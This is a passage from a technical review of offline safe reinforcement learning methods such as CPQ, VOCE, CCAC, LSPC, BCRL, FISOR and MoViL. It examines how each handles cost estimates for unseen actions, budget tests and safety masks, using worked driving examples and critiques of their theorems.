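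The log contains no drives by a new policy. Importance weighting therefore multiplies the cost of each logged drive by the policy's probability of taking the logged actions, divided by the drivers' probability of taking them. Le and colleagues note that such estimates are unbiased but often vary widely. If the two probabilities can differ by 1 per cent at each step, the weight of a 1,000-step drive can reach about 21,000. The margin of 1.94 then becomes roughly 40,000, and no useful policy passes. Calculating the weights also requires the drivers' action probabilities, which a log of human driving does not include.

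Le and colleagues instead estimate cost by regression on the logged data, which reduces variance but can introduce bias. The test then again depends on coverage and the choice of functions. Importance weighting works best for short episodes and policies that differ from the drivers in only a few decisions.

Testing more policies also weakens the guarantee. If a developer tries 20 unsafe policies, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one passes. Dividing δ by the number of candidates restores the guarantee, but each policy must then pass by a larger margin.

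## Can cost estimates for unseen actions be improved or avoided?

No method can learn the cost of an untried action from the log alone. Some methods keep CPQ's penalty but try to avoid applying it to familiar actions by mistake. Others train the critics only on logged actions, so they don't need values for unfamiliar actions or a penalty on them.

### Why an autoencoder flags rare but valid actions

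Xu and colleagues noticed that their detector sometimes flagged in-distribution actions and gave them costs that were too high. The autoencoder's training objective suggests why. It pushes the codes of the whole log towards the standard normal distribution, while accurate reconstruction requires different actions to have different codes. In the ideal case, an action that the drivers took with probability p has codes that fill a share p of that distribution, and its divergence is ln(1/p). That is 0.69 for an action taken half the time and 4.6 for one taken 1 per cent of the time. With a threshold of d = 1, the detector would flag every action that the drivers took less than about 37 per cent of the time.

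A real encoder only approximates this, but the example shows that the divergence measures an action's relative frequency, not the amount of evidence about it. An action taken 1% of the time has ten examples if the situation occurs 1,000 times in the log, and 10,000 if it occurs a million times. Ten thousand examples are plenty for estimating the action's cost, but the divergence is 4.6 in both cases.

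The mistake is most damaging when the rare action is the safe one. If only one driver in 100 slows down at a blind junction, the detector may flag slowing down. The penalty then raises its cost above l, and the mask removes it along with speeding. Xu and colleagues suggest energy scores, another technique for detecting unfamiliar inputs, as a possible replacement for the detector. A new detector will help with this problem only if it can distinguish an action with few examples from one that is merely uncommon relative to other actions.

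### Matching the penalty to the evidence

An earlier method, conservative safety critics, penalised cost estimates without a detector. Bharadhwaj and colleagues proposed it in 2020 for learners that collect data during training. The critic estimates the probability of a catastrophic failure, and is trained with the mirrored form of CQL's loss, which Xu and colleagues rejected for CPQ. If the estimate for a proposed action exceeds a threshold, the learner rejects that action and samples another. The main theorem shows that, with high confidence, each new policy's probability of failure is at most the chosen limit plus error terms. Unlike an offline learner, this learner can correct an underestimate with new data.

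Exclusively penalised Q-learning (2024) addresses the opposite error, unnecessary pessimism, in offline learning without a cost signal. CQL can lower reward estimates even where data are ample, so the newer method reduces the penalty in states where the dataset covers the policy's actions well. Exclusively penalised Q-learning reports less underestimation and better returns. The same idea could apply to a cost penalty, but the method has no cost critic.

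Guan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *VOCE*, derive how large a cost penalty has to be when the data are finite. VOCE lowers reward estimates and raises cost estimates, and its cost critic minimises

½ E[ ( Q_c(s, a) − c − γQ_c(s′, a′) )² ] − χ E[ Q_c(s, ã) ]

where ã comes from a distribution π_R meant to represent unknown actions and χ sets the strength of the penalty. In a table, each backup raises an entry by χπ_R/π_β. The sampling error of an entry with n examples is at most K/√n with high probability, where K depends on the cost scale, the discount factor and the confidence required. If the rise is at least as large as this error everywhere, the estimated cost is never below the true cost.

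This covers a case that CPQ's analysis leaves out, in which a dangerous manoeuvre looks safe because few of its logged attempts happened to go wrong. But the same value of χ applies to every action. Suppose a situation occurs 10,000 times, the drivers took one action 5,000 times and another 50 times, and π_R proposes both equally often. The rise for the rare action is 100 times that for the common one, although its sampling error is only ten times as large. If χ is just large enough for the common action, the rare one receives ten times the necessary penalty, so a rare but valid action is again at a disadvantage, even without a detector.

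The theorem also requires every penalised action to lie within the support of the behaviour policy, because π_β is in the denominator. CPQ's Theorem 1 has the same condition. Both results therefore cover rare actions but not actions that the drivers never took, for which the penalty is most needed.

VOCE uses its pessimistic critic differently from CPQ. It first computes an improved distribution over actions,

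q(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) exp( ( Q_r(s, a) − λQ_c(s, a) ) / η )

where λ is a Lagrange multiplier and η controls how far q may move from the current policy. It then trains the policy network to imitate q. Guan and colleagues object that some conservative methods cut trajectories short once they exceed the constraint, which makes it hard to find rewarding policies. CPQ's mask has this effect.

Without a mask, however, the size of the penalty matters. In the earlier example with three actions, A had a reward of 5 and a cost of 4, and the unseen action C had a reward of 12 and a penalised cost of 15. CPQ removes C because 15 exceeds the limit of 10. With λ = 0.5, C scores 4.5 and A scores 3, so q favours C. The order reverses only if λ is above about 0.64. Xu and colleagues had abandoned a similar combination of a penalised critic and a multiplier, but such combinations can evidently work. Guan and colleagues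 report competitive rewards and better safety than earlier methods on four simulated navigation tasks, using datasets they collected themselves.

*POCE* (2024) changes the Bellman backup instead of adding a penalty. It describes a conditional backup that prevents underestimates of cost and still converges to a single solution. The backup applies to limits on total cost and limits at each step.

### Learning which actions exceed a budget

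*Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces CCAC, which makes the detector's definition of OOD depend on a cost budget. CCAC gives each logged trajectory a starting budget equal to its total cost and subtracts each cost as it occurs. A drive with three collisions starts with a budget of 3 and has 2 left after the first. For a given budget b, a state-action pair is OOD if taking the action would lead to a cost above b. Unlike under the usual definition, an action that appears thousands of times in the data can still be OOD if the budget is small.

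Training uses four components:

1. An autoencoder learns to generate state-action pairs for a given budget. CPQ's autoencoder handles only actions, so CCAC can also produce new states.
2. A classifier learns to recognise pairs that exceed a budget. Its labels come from comparing the remaining cost of the logged trajectory with a budget drawn from the data. Reconstructed pairs keep the labels of their originals.
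3. The cost critic minimises its Bellman error while keeping the average estimate of the generated pairs with a classifier score above 0.5 at or above a target. Guo and colleagues suggest a target higher than any budget in the log.
4. The policy receives the budget as an input and maximises reward while keeping estimated cost within it. The reward critic has no penalty.

CCAC takes the cost limit as an input, so a developer can change it without the retraining that CPQ requires. Guo and colleagues report that CCAC adapts to limits absent from training and to limits that change during an episode.

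The classifier is less affected by rarity, since a rare action from low-cost drives gets a safe label. But its labels describe whole drives. Suppose 40 per cent of the drives containing a manoeuvre later had ten collisions each and the rest had none. The average cost is 4, against a budget of 1, but an accurate classifier would give the manoeuvre a score of 0.4 and leave it unpenalised. Only the critic's ordinary estimate could then exclude it.

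Actions that no driver took are harder to handle. The classifier has no labels for them, and the autoencoder learns to generate pairs like those in the log. CCAC might therefore never generate the hard-shoulder manoeuvre in the example, and the manoeuvre's falsely low cost estimate could go uncorrected. CPQ at least samples actions from the policy, where an overrated action will appear. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their definition differs from the usual one, but argue that overestimating costs still keeps the policy close to the data. They accept that this also raises the cost estimates of acceptable pairs near the boundary, but saw no noticeable harm from it.

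The budget and the critic may also use different scales. In the equations as written, the budget is an undiscounted sum of costs, while the critic estimates a discounted sum. In the first driving example, the discounted cost was about a tenth of the episode's total, so the test would allow about ten times the intended cost.

*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* also combines an autoencoder with a safety classifier. It trains and freezes both, then raises the costs and lowers the rewards of unsafe and OOD actions. Lowering the rewards gives some protection if an action's cost estimate remains too low, but an unnecessary penalty then distorts two estimates instead of one.

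### How expectile regression avoids unseen actions

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids having to decide which unseen actions to penalise. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) train a value function V(s) on the estimated values of logged actions. They fit it using an expectile, a generalisation of the mean that weights errors above and below it differently, so that V(s) can approach the value of the best logged action without taking a maximum over all actions.

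For a number τ between 0 and 1, the τ-expectile of a variable x is the value m that minimises

E[ |τ − 1(x < m)| (x − m)² ]

A value of x above m has weight τ and one below m has weight 1 − τ. Setting the derivative to zero gives the balance

τ E[ max(x − m, 0) ] = (1 − τ) E[ max(m − x, 0) ]

At τ = 0.5, the weights are equal and m is the ordinary mean. As τ approaches 1, the right side shrinks to zero. The left side must also shrink to zero, which requires almost no probability above m, so m moves up to the highest value that x can take. When x is the value of a logged action, this limit is the best value within the data's support.

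Suppose the log contains two actions in a state, a cautious one with a reward value of 5 and a bold one with a value of 9. An unlogged action has an estimated value of 12. The expectile always lies between 5 and 9, because the 12 never enters the loss:

| τ | Bold action in half the lines | Bold action in 1 per cent of the lines |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.00 | 5.04 |
| 0.9 | 8.60 | 5.33 |
| 0.99 | 8.96 | 7.00 |
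| 0.999 | 9.00 | 8.64 |

In the last column, a bold action taken once in 100 times barely raises the value at τ = 0.9, so a rare action again needs special treatment. Raising τ gives that action more influence, but it does the same for any logged action whose estimate is too high by chance.

IQL then uses V in the backup, setting the target for Q_r(s, a) to r + γV(s′). The target does not use a next action from the policy, so it cannot include an extrapolated value. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this the critical property of the method.

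*PIQL* (2025) explains that IQL learns a value function V separately from Q so that the expectile applies to the choice of action and not to chance in the environment. If one overtaking attempt in ten causes a cost of 10 and the rest cause none, the expected cost is 1. A 0.1-expectile taken directly over the outcomes would be only about 0.12, because it would give more weight to the nine lucky attempts, as if they had resulted from a better choice. IQL avoids this by training Q with an ordinary squared loss, which averages over the outcomes before V takes the expectile over actions.

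### Reversing the expectile for costs

The best action has the highest value for rewards but the lowest for costs, so cost estimates use a τ below 0.5, which reverses the weights. If the cautious action has a cost of 1, the bold one has a cost of 9 and both are equally common, the 0.5-expectile is 5, the 0.1-expectile is 1.8 and the 0.01-expectile is 1.08. An unlogged action with an estimated cost of 0.2 doesn't change these values because they are calculated only from logged actions.

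*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) uses this form and reports better results with smaller values of τ for cost. It describes the resulting cost estimate as more conservative, but the estimate is numerically lower. The estimate approximates the cost that would remain if the car always took the safest logged action from the next step on. It works well for checking whether a safe continuation exists, but it can be too low for a policy that also pursues reward. This explains how almost every logged action could count as feasible in most of the paper's environments once the remaining budget reached 15.

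A reward value with a high τ and a cost value with a low τ can also describe two different policies. The balance equation shows that an expectile is the mean under a reweighted version of the logged behaviour. In the example, the reward value of 8.6 at τ = 0.9 corresponds to choosing the bold action 90 per cent of the time, while the cost value of 1.8 corresponds to choosing the cautious action 90 per cent of the time. The policy with a reward of 8.6 has a cost of 8.2, but the estimates make it appear to meet a cost limit of 2. The best policy within that limit chooses the bold action an eighth of the time and has a reward of 5.5.

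### One policy behind both estimates

*C2IQL* (Liu, Li and Zhang, 2025) addresses this mismatch. The first version of its method, CIQL, extends the implicit reward update to problems with constraints and estimates cost under the same implicit policy. In the example, a cost estimate computed with the reward's weights would be 8.2, which is above the limit of 2, so the bold behaviour would be correctly rejected.

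The full method, C2IQL, adds a model that reconstructs the undiscounted total cost from discounted cost values, so an episode limit does not have to be converted into a discounted threshold. The model also needs other information, such as the state, because different totals can have nearly the same discounted value. With γ = 0.99, ten collisions 500 steps away and a single collision about 270 steps away both have a discounted cost of roughly 0.066. Like CCAC, C2IQL also takes the cost limit as an input, so that one policy can serve several limits.

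Sharing an implicit policy between the critics still leaves the question of which policy the car will run. IQL obtains an explicit policy through advantage-weighted regression, which trains a network to imitate logged actions and gives more weight to those with a higher value:

maximise E[ exp( β( Q_r(s, a) − V(s) ) ) log π(a|s) ]

Here β determines how strongly the weights favour better actions. *AlignIQL* (2024) points out that the resulting policy may not be the one whose value IQL has estimated. A cost critic may therefore be accurate for the implicit policy but not for the policy that is deployed.

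### Building a policy from safe logged actions

Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combine in-sample critics with an autoencoder that produces actions rather than detecting unfamiliar ones. They argue that CPQ's penalty distorts the value function and harms generalisation and safety.

Their method, LSPC, trains reward and cost critics with expectile regression. It then trains the autoencoder to reproduce logged actions with the weight

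exp( λ( V_c(s) − Q_c(s, a) ) )

Koirala and colleagues set λ = 2, so an action whose cost is 1 below the state's value has a weight of 7.4, and one whose cost is 1 above it has a weight of 0.14. The decoder therefore learns mainly from the safer actions. In the driving tasks, they also give no weight to lines with a cost value above 0.02.

LSPC produces two policies from this decoder. LSPC-S draws random codes near the centre of the normal distribution and decodes them into actions. LSPC-O trains a second encoder to choose codes that lead to high reward, and keeps every component of the code between −w and w. Usually w is 0.25, but it is 0.6 for most tasks in one of the three benchmark groups. On a driving task, a larger w raised both the reward and the cost of LSPC-O.

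The cost limit l does not appear in any of these losses. A developer adjusts safety indirectly through w, and Koirala and colleagues name the choice of w as a main limitation. For future work, they suggest deriving a relationship between w and cost.

LSPC keeps codes near the centre because training codes are densest there. But each code has 32 components, so a random code from the normal distribution typically lies about 5.7 from the centre, and the probability that all 32 components fall between −0.25 and 0.25 is about 3 × 10⁻²³. If the decoder uses only a few components, many training codes will resemble the codes LSPC selects in those components. If it uses most of them, it will hardly ever have trained on similar codes.

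Koirala and colleagues say that LSPC's asymmetric loss discourages underestimates of cost, but the printed formula pulls V_c down, because it weights the error by 0.7 when V_c is above Q_c and by 0.3 when it is below. For equally common costs of 1 and 9, it produces an estimate of 3.4, compared with 5 for a symmetric loss and 6.6 for a pessimistic loss with the two weights swapped. The estimates still include some pessimism, because the learner trains two cost critics and uses the larger estimate.

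Even so, the asymmetric loss made LSPC-O safer than the symmetric one in the paper's tests. This is probably because the lower expectile estimates an action's cost as if the driving that follows were careful, which leaves out costs that a careful driver could still avoid. LSPC compares the costs of actions with one another, not with a limit, so low estimates do no harm if they rank the actions correctly.

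### What LSPC's bounds assume

Koirala and colleagues also bound LSPC-O's reward and cost. Let π_s be the safe policy that the autoencoder represents, and π* the best safe policy. They assume that the KL divergence from the learned policy π to π_s is at most ε₁, and that from π_s to π* is at most ε₂. If no single step costs more than C_m, then

C(π) − l ≤ 2C_m/(1 − γ)² · ( √(ε₁/2) + √(ε₂/2) )

The shortfall in reward has the same bound, with the largest reward in a single step in place of C_m. The proof converts each divergence into a difference in action probabilities, and the sum of the two differences limits how differently π and π* act in a state. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) arises because different actions lead to different later states, and the other comes from adding up the discounted costs. Since π* meets the cost limit, π can exceed it by no more than the total difference in cost between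 the two policies.

This bound applies to true cost, unlike the first inequality in CPQ's Theorem 2, but it gives little information at ordinary discount factors. With γ = 0.99 and C_m = 1, the discounted cost cannot exceed 100, yet the bound is about 2,800 when both divergences are 0.01. It falls below 100 only if both divergences are smaller than about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. The second divergence is infinite if π_s ever takes an action that π* never takes, which is likely when π* must avoid certain dangerous actions entirely.

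The theorem also assumes most of its conclusion. Its assumptions together require the learned policy to be close to the best safe one. Any policy that meets this condition satisfies the bound, regardless of how its critics were trained. The theorem does not show that expectile regression and the autoencoder produce such a policy.

According to a second pair of theorems, both gaps shrink at a rate of 1/N^(1/4 + v) for any v > 0, where N is the number of logged lines. The theorems assume only that the log contains some safe data and that the set of policies meets a technical condition. The proof is for a policy fitted directly to the action probabilities of π* at the logged states, but the log does not contain those probabilities.

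The proof also removes the coverage ratio between the states that π* visits and those in the log, on the grounds that it averages 1. This step is invalid. Suppose a tenth of the logged states have a ratio of 10, the rest have a ratio of 0, and the two policies differ completely in that tenth but nowhere else. The average difference is then 1 over the states that π* visits but only 0.1 over the log. Removing the ratio makes the theorem appear to avoid the coverage assumptions that other offline guarantees need.

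The claimed rate is faster than the proof supports. By the central limit theorem, √N times the error of an average approaches a normal distribution, but the proof treats it as approaching zero. The rest of the argument would support a rate of about 1/N^(1/4), so halving the bound would take 16 times as much data.

### What in-sample learning gives up

An in-sample method cannot value an untried action, even if that action is safe. In the earlier ditch example, the critics' training would give no reason to favour swerving even if the road were clear. CPQ usually rejects the swerve as well, but an unpenalised critic might have generalised correctly from similar manoeuvres. Missing safe untried actions does little harm if the log contains many good alternatives, but much more if all the drivers had the same habits.

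Avoiding unseen actions during training also does not stop the finished policy from taking them. Advantage-weighted regression uses only logged actions, but the network it trains can output others. In the earlier example, drivers steered one unit left or right around an obstacle equally often. If both choices have the same weight, the best-fitting Gaussian policy has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so about 38 per cent of its actions lie within half a unit of straight ahead. If the developer uses only the mean action, the car drives into the obstacle every time. The diffusion policy that Zheng and colleagues use can represent steering left and steering right separately, which reduces this risk.

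LSPC has a similar weakness, because a continuous decoder that can steer both left and right must pass through intermediate actions as the code changes. Koirala and colleagues acknowledge that LSPC-O's second encoder can exploit decoder errors to increase reward, which may produce OOD or unsafe actions. LSPC-S draws its codes at random, so it is not trained to exploit these errors.

The critics offer no protection here because their training neither included the unseen action nor penalised it, so its estimated cost could be anything. The same problem arises if a developer replaces weighted regression with a search for the action with the highest estimated value. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does this for a choice among ten prices and describes the two steps as equivalent in the deterministic limit. They are equivalent only if the search is limited to prices logged for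 that state.

### What the ablations isolate

An experiment would have to change only how a method handles unseen actions to measure the benefit of handling them differently. Koirala and colleagues' ablations of LSPC do not do this, because they vary the width w, the strength λ of the cost weights and the expectile, while every version learns its critics from logged actions alone. In the expectile test, LSPC-S stayed safe with both the symmetric and asymmetric losses and earned more reward with the symmetric one. Lowering λ gave both LSPC-S and LSPC-O more reward but raised LSPC-O's costs.

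Another ablation swaps the two roles, so that the autoencoder learns rewarding actions and the second encoder is trained to pick safe ones among them. On a simulated running robot, the second encoder could not reduce cost effectively with a narrow range of codes. A wider range reduced the cost but also the reward. These results support learning the safe actions first, however the critics treat unseen actions.

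Comparing LSPC with CPQ does not isolate the effect either, because LSPC also changes the critics, how it obtains a policy and what it uses the autoencoder for. Among penalty methods, Xu and colleagues' comparison of detector thresholds comes closer, since it changes only how many actions CPQ flags. It shows that the detector's strictness matters, but not how much CPQ would gain from flagging the right actions. Guo and colleagues report that the size of the dataset often limited learning from logged pairs alone. This supports generating extra pairs, but does not separate the effect of more data from that of better cost estimates for unseen actions.

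## What should the mask test, and when should it act?

CPQ's mask compares an action's expected future cost under the current policy with a fixed threshold l. A mask could instead compare cost with the episode's remaining budget, or check whether the car can still avoid every future violation. It could also act just before the trained policy takes an action, either in addition to acting during training or instead of it.

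### Three tests on one drive

Suppose the cost limit for a drive is 3, each scrape costs 1, and discounting is small enough to ignore. The driver faces three choices:

1. Cut through a car park, with a 10 per cent chance of two scrapes, or go round by a safe street.
2. Squeeze through an alley, which always causes two scrapes, or stay on a safe main road.
3. Join a fast road or take a safe back street. The current policy would have four scrapes on the fast road, but a careful driver would have none.

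The current policy prefers the car park, the alley and the back street. On this drive, the car is unlucky and gets two scrapes in the car park, which leaves a budget of 1. It then takes the main road, so it still has a budget of 1 at the last choice.

| Action | Expected cost under current policy | Lowest achievable expected cost | Budget left | Fixed threshold, l = 3 | Remaining budget | Avoidance |
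|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car park | 2.2 | 0.2 | 3 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Alley | 2 | 2 | 1 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Fast road | 4 | 0 | 1 | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The fixed threshold allows the alley because it does not count the two earlier scrapes. The current policy averages 2.2 scrapes per drive, which meets the CMDP's limit, but one drive in ten ends with four scrapes. The budget test prevents these four-scrape drives. The avoidance test also rejects the car park because it allows no chance of a scrape.

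The fixed threshold rejects the fast road because of how the current policy would drive there. The other two tests admit it because they are based on what the best possible driving would achieve. Admitting the fast road is safe only if the tests also restrict what the car does there.

### Testing against the remaining budget

*Beyond Hard Constraints* develops the budget test, which it calls budget-conditioned reachability. Let Q_c*(s, a) be the lowest expected discounted cost that any policy can achieve after taking action a in state s, and let V_c*(s) be the minimum of Q_c*(s, a) over all actions. An action passes if Q_c*(s, a) is at most the remaining budget b. Whenever V_c*(s) ≤ b, at least the action with the lowest Q_c*(s, a) passes.

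CPQ's mask has no such guarantee, because its cost estimates depend on the current policy. On the circular track described earlier, a fast step cost 1 and a slow step 0, with γ = 0.9 and l = 5. Once the policy always drove fast, every action failed. Under the budget test, a fast step always has Q_c* = 1 and a slow step 0, however the current policy drives. After each step, the budget becomes

b′ = (b − c) / γ

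where dividing by γ converts the budget to the next step's scale. A car that drives fast whenever the test allows takes six fast steps, by which time its budget has fallen from 5 to 0.59. It then takes five slow steps while the budget recovers to just over 1, and can drive fast again. The discounted cost never exceeds 5.

In a deterministic environment, this test admits exactly the deterministic policies that meet the limit. When outcomes are random, it can pass an action that leads to a state where every action fails. Suppose an action has no immediate cost and leads half the time to roadworks, where the lowest possible expected cost is 4, and otherwise to a clear road. With γ = 0.9, Q_c* is 1.8, so the action passes with a budget of 2. The update then gives a budget of 2.2 at the roadworks, where every action has an expected cost of at least 4 and so fails.

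*Beyond Hard Constraints* therefore proposes a soft update:

b′ = V_c*(s′) + ( b − Q_c*(s, a) ) / γ

This gives a budget of 4.2 at the roadworks, where the car needs more, and 0.2 on the clear road, while the average stays at 2.2. CPQ could not learn to drive through roadworks whose unavoidable cost exceeded l. This update removes that obstacle by allowing an unlucky drive to exceed the original limit, provided that lucky drives stay far enough below it.

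The paper proves that if the initial limit is at least the average of V_c* over starting states, any policy that takes only actions that pass the test keeps its expected discounted cost within the limit. The test may also exclude some policies that would have met the limit. The proof requires exact values of Q_c* and V_c*, but the algorithm, BCRL, estimates them by expectile regression on the logged data.

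Errors in these estimates affect the two updates differently. The simple update subtracts each cost as it occurs, so a collision reduces the budget even if the critic failed to predict it. The soft update doesn't use observed costs, so if the critic wrongly returned 0 everywhere, the soft budget would grow by a factor of 1/γ at every step, however many collisions the car had.

BCRL applies its test while building the training data. For each logged transition, it draws a random budget between Q_c*(s, a) and the largest possible cost, and adds that budget to the state. It then trains a policy on this data with ordinary implicit Q-learning. This keeps every logged transition but pairs each action only with budgets of at least Q_c*(s, a). At execution, the policy takes the current budget as an input, and BCRL runs no further check on the chosen action.

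On a small grid world where the optimum can be computed, the soft version met the limit with a small loss of reward, and this loss disappeared as movements became less random. The paper also tested BCRL in a simulator built from about two years of ship movements in the Singapore Strait. BCRL had a close-encounter rate of 26 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for the recorded captains, and reached the destination in 88 per cent of trials. CCAC reduced the rate to 11 per cent but never reached the destination.

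The paper extends the test to several kinds of cost by requiring an action to fit every budget. With this requirement, the guarantee that some action passes may no longer hold. Suppose braking avoids a collision but exceeds the energy budget, while swerving stays within the energy budget but doesn't avoid the collision. Each budget then has an action that fits it, but no action fits both.

### Testing whether the car can avoid every violation

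Hamilton–Jacobi reachability tracks the worst moment of the future instead of its total cost. It starts from a function h(s) that is at most zero in a safe state and positive during a violation. The value of a state is

V_h*(s) = min over policies of the largest h on the path from s

If V_h*(s) ≤ 0, some policy avoids every violation from s, so s is a feasible state. Zheng and colleagues learn this value from a log in their method, FISOR. As Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, describe it, FISOR sets h to −1 in safe states and 25 in violations, and uses the backup

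Q_h(s, a) ← (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max( h(s), V_h(s′) )

The maximum replaces the sum in an ordinary cost backup. V_h comes from expectile regression that favours the safest logged actions.

The (1 − γ) term makes repeated backups converge, but it also makes distant crashes harder to detect. The backup gives a state k steps before an unavoidable crash a value of 26γᵏ − 1. With γ = 0.99, this value is 24.7 one step before the crash and falls below zero at 325 steps, where the test would wrongly classify the state as feasible. If violations had a value of 1 instead of 25, this would happen at 69 steps. A car crash is rarely unavoidable 325 steps ahead, but a vehicle that has passed its last charging station could be certain to run out of charge that far in advance.

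The large value for violations has a drawback, because expectile regression still gives some weight to bad actions. Suppose half the logged actions in a state keep the agent safe forever and half lead to a crash at the next step. With a weight of 0.9 on the safer side, the state's value is about 1.6, so the test classifies it as infeasible despite the safe actions. About 73 per cent of the logged actions would have to be safe for the state to pass. If violations had a value of 1, about 10 per cent would be enough.

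### Different goals for feasible and infeasible states

CPQ's policy learns nothing from a state where every action fails the test. In feasible states, FISOR trains the policy to maximise reward while keeping the worst future value of h at or below zero. In infeasible states, it trains the policy to ignore reward and minimise that worst value, so the policy still learns to brake when a car is going too fast to avoid a wall. FISOR also penalises the policy for departing from the data in both kinds of state.

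Because h takes only two values, however, this second objective does not depend on the number of collisions, and the maximum is 25 whether there is one or ten. If a collision is unavoidable after either of two actions, only the discounting distinguishes them, and it favours the action that delays the first collision longer.

FOCAL, the method of Keswani and colleagues, keeps the two objectives but changes how the policy learns from them. FISOR uses advantage-weighted regression, whose exponential weights magnify errors in the critic. An overestimate of 3 in the exponent multiplies the weight by 20. FOCAL uses an autoencoder to reconstruct each logged action a as â, and minimises

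‖a − â‖² − λ_r Q_r(s, â) in feasible states

‖a − â‖² + λ_h Q_h(s, â) in infeasible states

Each logged line therefore trains the policy towards either higher reward or lower hazard, but not both. FOCAL leaves out lines where the state is feasible but the logged action is not.

Keswani and colleagues prove that under exponential weighting, the variance of the policy update grows exponentially with the critic's error, whereas in FOCAL it grows only in proportion to the variance of that error. The proof assumes uncapped exponential weights, although practical methods cap them. An experiment with capped weights also supports choosing FOCAL. On two simulated robot tasks, exponential weighting exceeded the cost limit at several points during training, while FOCAL stayed below it.

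The feasible objective contains no hazard term, so the reward term can make a barely safe action unsafe. FOCAL limits how far the training target can move, but this limit does not cover the actions that the finished policy generates, so FOCAL checks those too. It generates candidates, keeps those with Q_h ≤ 0 and takes the one with the highest estimated reward. Near the boundary of the feasible set, it also draws candidates from a narrower range of codes. On a simulated walking robot, FOCAL took 1.4 seconds to run 1,000 steps, compared with about 18 seconds for FISOR, whose diffusion policy builds each action in several passes.

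### Building the safe set one step at a time

*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* replaces the discounted value with yes-or-no tests of whether a state belongs to each of a sequence of sets. Its method, MoViL, starts with K₀, the states with no violation now. Each later set, K₁, K₂ and so on, contains the states in the previous set from which some action is certain to lead back into that set. If a car is two steps from a wall and needs three steps to stop, its state is in K₁ but not in K₂. The sets shrink towards K∞, the states from which the agent can stay safe forever. The paper proves this convergence for continuous transition probabilities and closed, bounded sets of actions.

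To estimate the next set from a log, MoViL labels a transition 1 if it has no violation and its next state is in the previous set, and 0 otherwise. A classifier then estimates, for each state, the share of logged actions labelled 1. A state stays in the set if this share is at least p_min, which the paper sets to 0.1. The labels do not fade with distance, so the method avoids the 325-step problem.

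Wrongly removing a state does more lasting damage than wrongly keeping one, because MoViL can still remove a state in a later round but never restores one. A wrongful removal may also deprive earlier states of their only safe continuation. MoViL therefore protects from removal any logged state that was followed by enough safe steps in the log.

The paper's recovery theorem says when this procedure works. Let C be a set of currently safe states. The theorem assumes that:

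- transitions are deterministic, and the conditions for the sets to converge hold;
- in every state in C, the drivers had a probability of at least α of taking an action that caused no violation and stayed in C;
- in every state still under consideration, each round's classifier overestimates the share of safe actions by at most ε₊ and underestimates it by at most ε₋;
- ε₊ < p_min ≤ α − ε₋.

Then, writing K̂ for the learned sets, in every round k

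C ⊆ K̂_k ⊆ K_k

and the limit of the learned sets contains C and lies within K∞.

The theorem follows from the error bounds. A state with no safe continuation has a true share of zero, so its estimate is at most ε₊, which is below p_min, and MoViL removes it. A state in C has an estimate of at least α − ε₋, which is at least p_min, so MoViL keeps it. With p_min = 0.1 and errors of up to 0.05 in both directions, α must be at least 0.15. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that MoViL will keep a state from which only one driver in 100 took the safe way out.

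The bound on classifier error must hold in every state that remains in the set, including states far from the log, where the error is not measured. The test can also fail when transitions are random. If every action in some state has a 50 per cent chance of causing a collision, about half the logged transitions from that state will have label 1. The state then passes the 10 per cent test although no action there is safe, because the classifier cannot distinguish a driver's good choice from good luck.

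### The Dubins-car test

MoViL's paper checks the learned set on a problem small enough for a numerical solution. A Dubins car moves at constant speed and can only steer. It must avoid a round obstacle, and the log holds 200,000 random transitions. FVI, a third method in the comparison, uses the true equations of motion instead of a log. The table shows averages over three training runs:

| Method | Overlap with the reference safe set | Unsafe states called safe | Safe states called unsafe | Training time |
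|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 99.34% | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 seconds |
| FISOR | 94.48% | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 seconds |
| FVI | 99.07% | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 seconds |

MoViL recovers most of the safe states that FISOR rejects, but it also accepts about one unsafe state in 240. FISOR's rejection of safe states is consistent with the arithmetic above, because random steering near an obstacle often leads to a crash, which raises the value of states that a careful driver could escape.

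The overlap score is a poor measure of danger. It is the number of states in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The reported rates imply that the test data had about ten safe states for every unsafe one, so a classifier that called every state safe would score about 90 per cent. For a mask, the share of unsafe states called safe matters more, and FISOR did best on that measure.

### Masking in training and masking at execution

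A mask in training changes what the policy plans to do. Suppose a car can take one of two streets. The first leads to a junction where the best action has a reward of 10 but fails the safety test, and the only other action has a reward of 2. The second leads to a safe reward of 6. With a mask in the reward backup, the streets have values of 2 and 6 once the policy has adapted, so the car takes the second. If the mask acts only at execution, the first street still has an estimated value of 10, so the car takes it and gets 2 because the mask blocks the best action.

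However, a mask at execution checks the action the car is about to take, which CPQ never does. A developer can also change the limit at execution without retraining the critics, provided their estimates do not depend on it.

Deep constrained Q-learning (2020) removes the same unsafe actions from the maximum in the reward backup and from the choices available to the car on the road. Recovery RL (2020) uses one policy to pursue the task and a second that takes over whenever a risk critic's estimate for the proposed action exceeds a threshold. The critic first learns from a log of violations, but the task policy then learns by acting in the environment.

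Constraint-adaptive policy switching (CAPS, 2025) is an offline method that trains several policies on one log, each with a different balance of reward and cost. At each step of execution, it uses the policy with the highest estimated future reward among those that satisfy the current cost constraint.

The Q-learning penalised transformer (QPT) of Hu and colleagues gets its alternatives from a single policy. The policy is a transformer that predicts the next action from recent history, a target reward and a target cost. Its training loss has terms for imitating the logged actions, raising Q_r and lowering Q_c. At execution, QPT varies the target reward to generate candidate actions (50 by default). It takes the one with the highest Q_r among those whose Q_c is within the remaining cost target, which falls as costs occur.

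Like CCAC's, this budget test appears to compare a discounted cost estimate with an undiscounted budget, so it can allow actions that are too costly.

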